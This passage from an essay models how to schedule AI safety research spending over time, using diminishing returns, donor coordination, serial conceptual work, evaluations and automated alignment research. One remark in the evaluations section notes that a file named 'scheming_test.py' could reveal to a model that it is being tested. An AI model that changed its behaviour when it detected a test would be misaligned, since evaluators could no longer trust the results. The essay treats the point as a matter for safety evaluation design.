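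Gan asks how unproductive safety research could be before these promises become impossible to keep. Gan doesn't calculate the exact limit but places it between 57 and 69 percent of the productivity in the main scenario. No policy can keep both promises below 57 percent, while a simple one keeps them at 69 percent or above. This policy puts everything into safety during the first year. By the end of that year the company has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50, and the rest continues to go to safety.

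The first phase is extreme because of the regulator's goal. A regulator who wants as much safety knowledge as possible by a certain date, and gives no weight to customers in the meantime, will choose a safety share of 100 percent for any y that rises with s. The curvature of y affects only how much this speeds up learning. If returns follow a square root, using 20 times the usual share makes learning 2.7 times as fast, and the required knowledge takes at least 17 months to produce. If returns are linear, learning is 10.5 times as fast and the same knowledge takes about four and a half months.

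At the lowest safety research productivity at which the guarantee holds, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, a learning phase of 7.5 months is enough and the loss falls to about 4 percent.

Gan states that the construction shows the promises can be kept, not that learning first is the best timing. Gan examines timing separately by comparing different start dates for a 12-month pause in development, during which capability research's computing power is moved to safety.

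| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to begin | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 47.9 points |

Starting the pause immediately is best, or very nearly best, in the first three rows. In the last row, an immediate pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points, and waiting nine months would lower it by about three more. These differences come from what happens to productivity and old knowledge while the company waits, not from the parallelization penalty, since the pause has the same intensity in every row.

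### Models that choose a total, a date or a speed

Several other recent models address safety and timing but don't schedule safety effort. Jones treats the coming decade as a single period, and the catastrophe either happens at the end of it or doesn't. Each unit of spending reduces the part of the risk that money can affect by the same proportion, and spending one year's entire GDP would halve that part. With a 1 percent risk, half of which money can affect, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP throughout the decade. Across many random draws of the parameters, the best share averages a little over 8 percent.

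In this model, risk depends only on total spending, so there is no parallelization penalty. Extending the model to single years shows that spreading out the spending can still be better, because the money would otherwise go to consumption. Suppose society wants to spend half of one year's GDP in total. Spending 5 percent a year for ten years would reduce risk as much as spending 50 percent in one year. In Jones's utility function, the loss from consuming a fraction c of income is proportional to 1/c − 1. Ignoring growth and discounting, the loss over the decade is 0.53 for the steady plan and 1.0 for the one-year plan, so concentrating the spending in one year almost doubles the welfare loss.

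*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also compares safety with consumption. It asks what fraction of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to ensure that advanced AI doesn't lead to disaster. The fraction is constant by assumption, so the answer isn't evidence that steady spending is better than any other schedule.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two rivals who choose when to deploy AGI, but not how much to spend on research in a given month. Its main result is that a larger possible catastrophe doesn't slow the race. A catastrophe would harm both rivals equally whoever caused it, so its size doesn't affect whether they deploy now or wait.

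In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies choose their speed. Each puts a constant share of its computing power into capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. Three competing companies finish the takeoff in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months. The model keeps the curve y, which limits what a safety requirement can achieve. Raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent makes learning only 1.6 times as fast, whereas linear returns would make it three times as fast. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under the slower common rule.

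*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) contains a true corner solution, but in the speed of development. In its model, companies face a safety threshold that rises over time. Under the conditions of one of its proofs, a company below the threshold should advance at full speed until it reaches the threshold and then keep pace with it. This is Spence and Starrett's most rapid approach path, with capability as the stock that the planner brings to its target level.

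The table sorts the models by their choice variable and by where diminishing returns apply. It includes the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* for comparison. Of the models that schedule safety effort over time, only Gan's model and Cook and Corlouer's model apply diminishing returns to effort within a single period, and both contain other nonlinear terms that could also produce a gradual schedule.

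| Model | What the planner or company chooses | Curve on effort within a period | Curve on accumulated work | Curve on the other use of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer | Spending each year | Exponents 0.3 and 0.2 | S-shaped | None |
| *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* | Spending each decade | None | S-shaped | Logarithm of leftover money |
| Gan, dividing computing power | Shares during the takeoff | Square root on half of learning | Each unit removes a constant fraction of the danger | Square root of customer service |
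| Gan, risk ceilings | A policy that keeps two promises | Same | Same | No weight on customers when testing feasibility |
| Gan, competing companies | One constant research share | Same, but safety effort is fixed | Same | None |
| Jones | One total for a decade | None | Each unit removes a constant fraction of the avoidable risk | Consumption |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | A deployment date | No choice of effort | Diminishing returns to research time | None |

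## Which assumption fits safety research

The advice from most of these models, including those by Cook and Corlouer and in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, applies to the field as a whole. A person who gives money or time usually controls only a tiny part of the field, and the best schedule for that person can be quite different.

### The small donor and the whole field

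Let X be everyone else's effort in a given year and x one donor's own. The field's progress is g(X + x), and the donor adds

g(X + x) − g(X) ≈ g′(X)·x

The right side is linear in x. If other people spend $200 million in a year and g is a square root, even a gift of $20 million adds 98 percent of what the linear formula predicts. Nearly every donor therefore faces linear returns, however sharply returns diminish for the field. Such a donor does best by giving everything on the date when V(t)·g′(X(t)) is highest.

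That date depends on what other people do. The earlier two-year example had square-root returns and a 20 percent chance that the deadline falls between the years. If other donors in that example have put 80 units into year one and 20 into year two, one more unit adds 0.056 in year one and 0.089 in year two, after allowing for the risk of being late, so a small donor should give everything in year two. If the others have split theirs evenly, the small donor should give everything in year one. At the field's ideal split of 61/39, the donor's timing makes no difference.

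A donor counts as small until their own money is enough to close the gap. If the other donors put 80 units into year one and 20 into year two, a donor with 31 units, almost a quarter of the resulting total, should still put all of it into year two.

Cook and Corlouer thought in 2022 that the field was spending too slowly. If they were right and other funders weren't about to spend faster, a dollar did more good then than it would later. So a small donor who accepted their advice for the field should have given everything immediately.

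When many small donors reason this way at the same time, they can all end up funding the same year. Suppose there are 100 donors with one unit each, and each expects the others to split their money evenly. Each finds that a unit is worth 25 percent more in year one, so all 100 units go there, and the expected research stock is 10.0 instead of 12.8. If they all expect a crowd in year one, they all wait, and the expected stock is 8.0. Donors can avoid this by committing one after another, if they can see the earlier commitments. Each then picks the year that is short of money, and the total settles near 61/39 even though every donor is at a corner. Donors who can't see one another's plans could each choose year one with a probability of 61 percent.

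Donors with different forecasts may divide the years between them. Say one donor has 60 units and gives the field a 50 percent chance of reaching year two, while another has 40 units and puts the chance at 95 percent. The first would like the total split 80/20 between years one and two, and the second about 53/47. The first donor then gives everything in year one and the second gives everything in year two. Neither wants to move their own money, though each would like to move some of the other's. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds the same pattern among funders who discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the more patient funders spend nothing early and the less patient ones spend nothing later.

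The assumption of linear returns fails for a donor whose budget is small relative to the field but large relative to a single project. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that large funders at first have to choose among organizations that already exist, so individual donors with independent views can start projects that would otherwise never happen. A new project has a minimum useful scale, so a gift that would fund one project properly for a year may achieve nothing if the donor splits it between two projects.

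### Conceptual work

Some safety research consists mainly of finding the right concepts. A researcher might ask what it means for an AI system to deceive someone, or what evidence would show that a system is safe to release. Each answer tends to depend on earlier ones, so a bigger team can't answer all the questions at once.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) compares such work to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before starting the next. Ord thinks this serial depth is a reason to do some research early, but is less certain of it than of anything else in the essay. It isn't clear how many years ahead the work has to start, and the business examples Ord knew of covered a couple of years at most.

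Nearsightedness, by contrast, is a reason to delay specific research. Ord thought that such research done decades in advance could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He therefore advised the field to concentrate for a decade on choosing directions, building skills and recruiting. Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, so his case for waiting is much weaker for anyone who now expects AGI within a few years.

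To see how serial depth affects a schedule, suppose a safety theory needs three ideas, one after another, and each takes a small group five years no matter how many people join. The chance of finishing before the deadline is as follows.

| Hazard per year | Start now | Start in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 67% |
| 5% | 47% | 37% |
| 10% | 22% | 14% |
| 37% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

Extra people don't help here, so yearly effort has a low cap, and the best schedule is to start immediately and work steadily at the cap for 15 years. At a hazard of 37 percent, the theory will almost certainly come too late even if the group starts today, so the planner should fund a shorter project instead. A long chain of steps is worth starting immediately or not at all, unless better information or faster methods are on the way.

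Faster methods may well be on the way. Suppose a project would take 15 years at today's pace, but in five years AI can do each step ten times as fast. A group that starts today will have ten years of work left at that point and will finish it in one. A group that waits until then to start will need 18 months. Starting today therefore brings the result forward by only six months. If AI can't speed up the steps, starting today brings the result forward by five years.

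The evidence on this is mixed. The computer-checked proofs that agents wrote in 2026 show that AI can work through a stated mathematical problem in days or weeks. Deciding what to state is a separate task, which Africa (2026) calls formalization in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*. Africa considers it the main bottleneck for most of the research agendas on Africa's own team, where three of the five still lacked precise enough questions. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to make formalization about twice as fast, with no sudden jump for 18 months. That forecast rests mostly on conversations with researchers, and Africa knew of no good benchmark for the skill.

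Leading conceptual researchers also tend to develop their own theories instead of joining someone else's. Suppose each theory takes between 10 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, and assistants can't speed it up. On average, one researcher needs 25 years, the fastest of ten needs about 12.7, and the fastest of 100 needs about 10.3, so having 100 researchers instead of one makes the field only about 2.4 times as fast.

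These returns diminish steeply, but they don't favour a slower schedule. If the deadline is exactly 15 years away, one researcher has a 17 percent chance of finishing in time, and ten who start together have an 84 percent chance that at least one will. Starting two researchers a year for five years would lower that chance to 66 percent. The field needs many different theories under way early, each with a few people and secure funding.

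### Experiments on current models

In experimental work, a researcher trains or prompts a model and measures the result, often within hours. The most likely causes of a parallelization penalty are duplicated work and a shortage of computing power. A planner who assigns researchers to different directions and buys enough computing power may therefore get nearly linear returns from adding researchers.

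Poor coordination also seems to leave much of the value intact. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that even the agents without assigned directions in the weak-to-strong experiment scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

A better reason to spread experiments over time is that their results go out of date. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production systems, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. This was one early trial of one idea with simple scoring, so it doesn't show that such methods generally fail to transfer. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), another account of the work on ten known faults, reports that the agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

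Obsolescence alone doesn't justify delaying research. If results lose relevance at a rate δ and the hazard h is constant, a unit of research is worth h/(h + δ) times as much as one that lasts forever. With h at 10 percent and δ at 50 percent, that fraction is one sixth. It is the same every year, so a planner with a linear success function should schedule the work as if results lasted forever. The schedule changes if the hazard is rising, because results from just before the dangerous years are more likely to be current when they matter. It also changes if Q levels off, because the planner has to keep replacing old knowledge instead of building a large stock once.

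Some experiments can't be run early because they need a model that doesn't exist yet. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After more than 50 attempts, the best version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, against 72 percent for the model that Anthropic released. A sensible plan therefore combines a steady programme of experiments with money reserved for each new generation of models.

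### Evaluations and red-teaming

An evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, and red-teaming means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Tests of different behaviours hardly depend on one another, so many agents can run them at once. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay about work at Anthropic, reports that Claude already did automated audits and most of the transcript reading.

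Judging the results is harder to divide. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated red-teaming involves many small decisions, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model does. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it.

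Shared mistakes limit how much extra tests can add. Suppose each test has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, all ten in a set of ten will miss it about six times in a million. If there is also a 10 percent chance that all the tests rely on the same false assumption and none can detect the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it rises to about 10 percent.

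| Number of tests | Chance that all miss the flaw, if independent | Chance that all miss it, with a 10% risk of a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

After the fifth test, another of the same kind is nearly useless, whether it is run now or next year, because returns diminish as evidence accumulates. A test based on different assumptions would help, but it may take time to invent.

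Evaluations also can't begin until the model they test is available, so the work naturally comes in a burst before each release. The size of that burst is limited by how much human reviewers can check. If 20 people can each check 50 findings a week and agents produce 5,000 in the final week, the company needs five weeks to review them. It has to train more reviewers in advance, delay the release or leave findings unread.

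### Engineering of safeguards

Safeguards include software that monitors a model's actions and limits on what the model can access. Once someone has specified what a safeguard must do, much of the remaining work is ordinary engineering. Africa expected AI to do nearly all such well-specified work within six to twelve months of March 2026. The parallelization penalty comes mainly from coordinating work on parts that have to fit together and from tests that can't start until the system is complete.

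There is little direct evidence of how large this penalty is for safety teams. *Alignment is not solved* reports an informal poll from late 2025 in which managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. Converting these answers into a productivity gain requires already knowing η. With linear returns, the answers imply that the tools raised a team's output by 11 to 33 percent. With square-root returns, losing those people would reduce output less, so the implied gain is only 5 to 15 percent.

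The best schedule depends on how long a safeguard stays useful. Protection against theft of a model's files can serve several generations of models, so a company has good reason to build it early. If a monitor relies on the details of one model, the company does better to build it shortly before that model's release, with a team small enough that coordination doesn't slow it much. If the company needs many separate safeguards, different teams can build them at the same time with little loss of efficiency. Steps that can't go faster, such as a three-month trial, set the deadline for starting.

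### Would AI researchers make returns linear?

An older estimate in *some thoughts on automating alignment research* shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Under its assumptions about computing power, each month of a leading AI company's head start corresponds to 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months. If output grows linearly with the number of researchers, that is 18,750 researcher-years of work. If output grows with the square root, 15,000 researchers achieve only about 122 times as much as one, so the same month yields about 153 researcher-years. Even with linear returns, a series of steps that must be done in order and takes humans 15 years would require a one-year head start.

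The case for nearly linear returns starts from cost and volume. Chen and colleagues put an agent's cost at roughly $4 an hour in model usage, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Wen and colleagues argue that handing well-specified problems to agents would also free people to work on vaguer and riskier ones. Many researchers worry that AI lacks taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, but Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments could make up for this.

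*Alignment is not solved* adds that decisions based on taste take up very little of researchers' time. If they take up 5 percent of it and AI does everything else almost instantly, research could go 20 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A commenter replies that judgment isn't a separate part of the work. Someone who writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. If such judgment takes up 40 percent of the work and people have to check all of it, research could go at most 2.5 times as fast.

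The essay proposes having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch random errors but do much less about errors that all the copies share. Bowkis and colleagues also expect training on human approval to leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers tend to miss. More copies would then produce more research but also more undetected errors, and people would miss even more under pressure to read it all.

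In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith takes a position between these. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to automate because people have a poor record of agreeing on questions they can't test. But automated experiments could improve the methods for checking conceptual work, and people could avoid delaying the research by reviewing it as it comes out and stepping in only when they find a problem. Carlsmith still lists shortages of time, computing power and staff among the most serious reasons the plan could fail, and offers no clever solution to them.

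Serial steps could return even in experimental work. The methods in Chen and colleagues' main experiments took about 30 minutes to train, but they warn that harder faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them. If one round of experiments takes three days, a month allows ten successive rounds, whether the field has 50 agents or 50,000.

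*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that useful automation depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers will limit the work more than a lack of intelligence will. If so, adding AI copies during the critical period can't make up for failing to prepare.

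How much research to do before that period depends on how human and AI research combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two models. In the additive model, the total is the sum of what humans and AI do, so human work today is a small part of it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, and their understanding multiplies its output. If humans have done 50 units of research so far and AI will later do 1,000, ten more units of human work now raise the total by about 1 percent in the additive model and by 20 percent in the multiplicative one.

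A commenter accepts that supervision may be the bottleneck but would spend the time on better tools for overseeing AI, since these would help with every research problem. The original poster doubts that anyone can measure whether such tools have made a powerful model safe enough to use. The commenter also recommends starting early on problems that AI will find hard to speed up, and on those that a few years of human effort could turn into problems AI can speed up.

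For problems with a clear score, nearly linear returns are plausible, although no one has measured them. Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are not so neat. Where people have to judge the results, a cap set by the number of good reviewers fits better than a straight line or a power law.

Nearly linear returns also don't necessarily mean that a funder should spend now. If the price of a given amount of AI research halves every year, waiting is equivalent to earning about 69 percent interest, compounded continuously. A funder who expects this and faces a hazard rate below that should save much of the money for agents. But money for training reviewers has to be spent first, because people take years to gain experience.

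### The cost of choosing the wrong exponent

A planner who can't tell which exponent is right can at least work out what a mistake would cost. Suppose the planner again spends a fixed share k of a one-unit fund each year, but now with no interest and a constant hazard h = 0.2, which puts the median deadline about three and a half years away. The earlier formula for the expected research stock becomes

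k^η/(h + η·k)

The best rate is then k = h/(1 − η), which is 0.4 a year if η = 0.5 and 2 a year if η = 0.9. The table shows the share of the best attainable stock that the planner keeps under each schedule. The last column compares each schedule with spending everything at once.

| Schedule | Share of the fund spent in the first year | η is really 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25, best for η = 0.2 | 22% | 100% | 97% | 72% | 56% |
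| k = 0.4, best for η = 0.5 | 33% | 98% | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| k = 0.7, a compromise | 50% | 90% | 96% | 94% | 78% |
| k = 2, best for η = 0.9 | 86% | 63% | 75% | 100% | 91% |

If η is 0.5, a planner who uses the schedule for 0.9 keeps about 75 percent of the attainable value. If η is 0.9, a planner who uses the schedule for 0.5 keeps about 84 percent. Spending too fast is the worse mistake, because crowding wastes more of the work than the deadline would have. With no interest, the hazard doesn't affect these percentages, because a higher hazard speeds up both schedules by the same factor.

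A planner who thinks η = 0.5 and η = 0.9 are equally likely should therefore lean towards the slower schedule if those two schedules are the only choices. But spending at k = 0.7 does better than either, since it loses at most about 6 percent in both cases. Planning as if returns were linear is much riskier. If η is 0.5, spending the whole fund evenly over one year keeps 57 percent of the attainable value, and spending it all within a month keeps only 18 percent.

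The asymmetry doesn't always favour caution. Between exponents of 0.2 and 0.5 it slightly favours faster spending, although either mistake causes only a small loss. It also isn't evidence about which exponent is right, and a planner who is fairly confident that returns are nearly linear should still spend quickly. It applies only to mistakes about η. At the same hazard, delaying a chain of dependent steps by five years lowers its chance of finishing in time by 63 percent, a bigger loss than confusing 0.5 with 0.9 in either direction.
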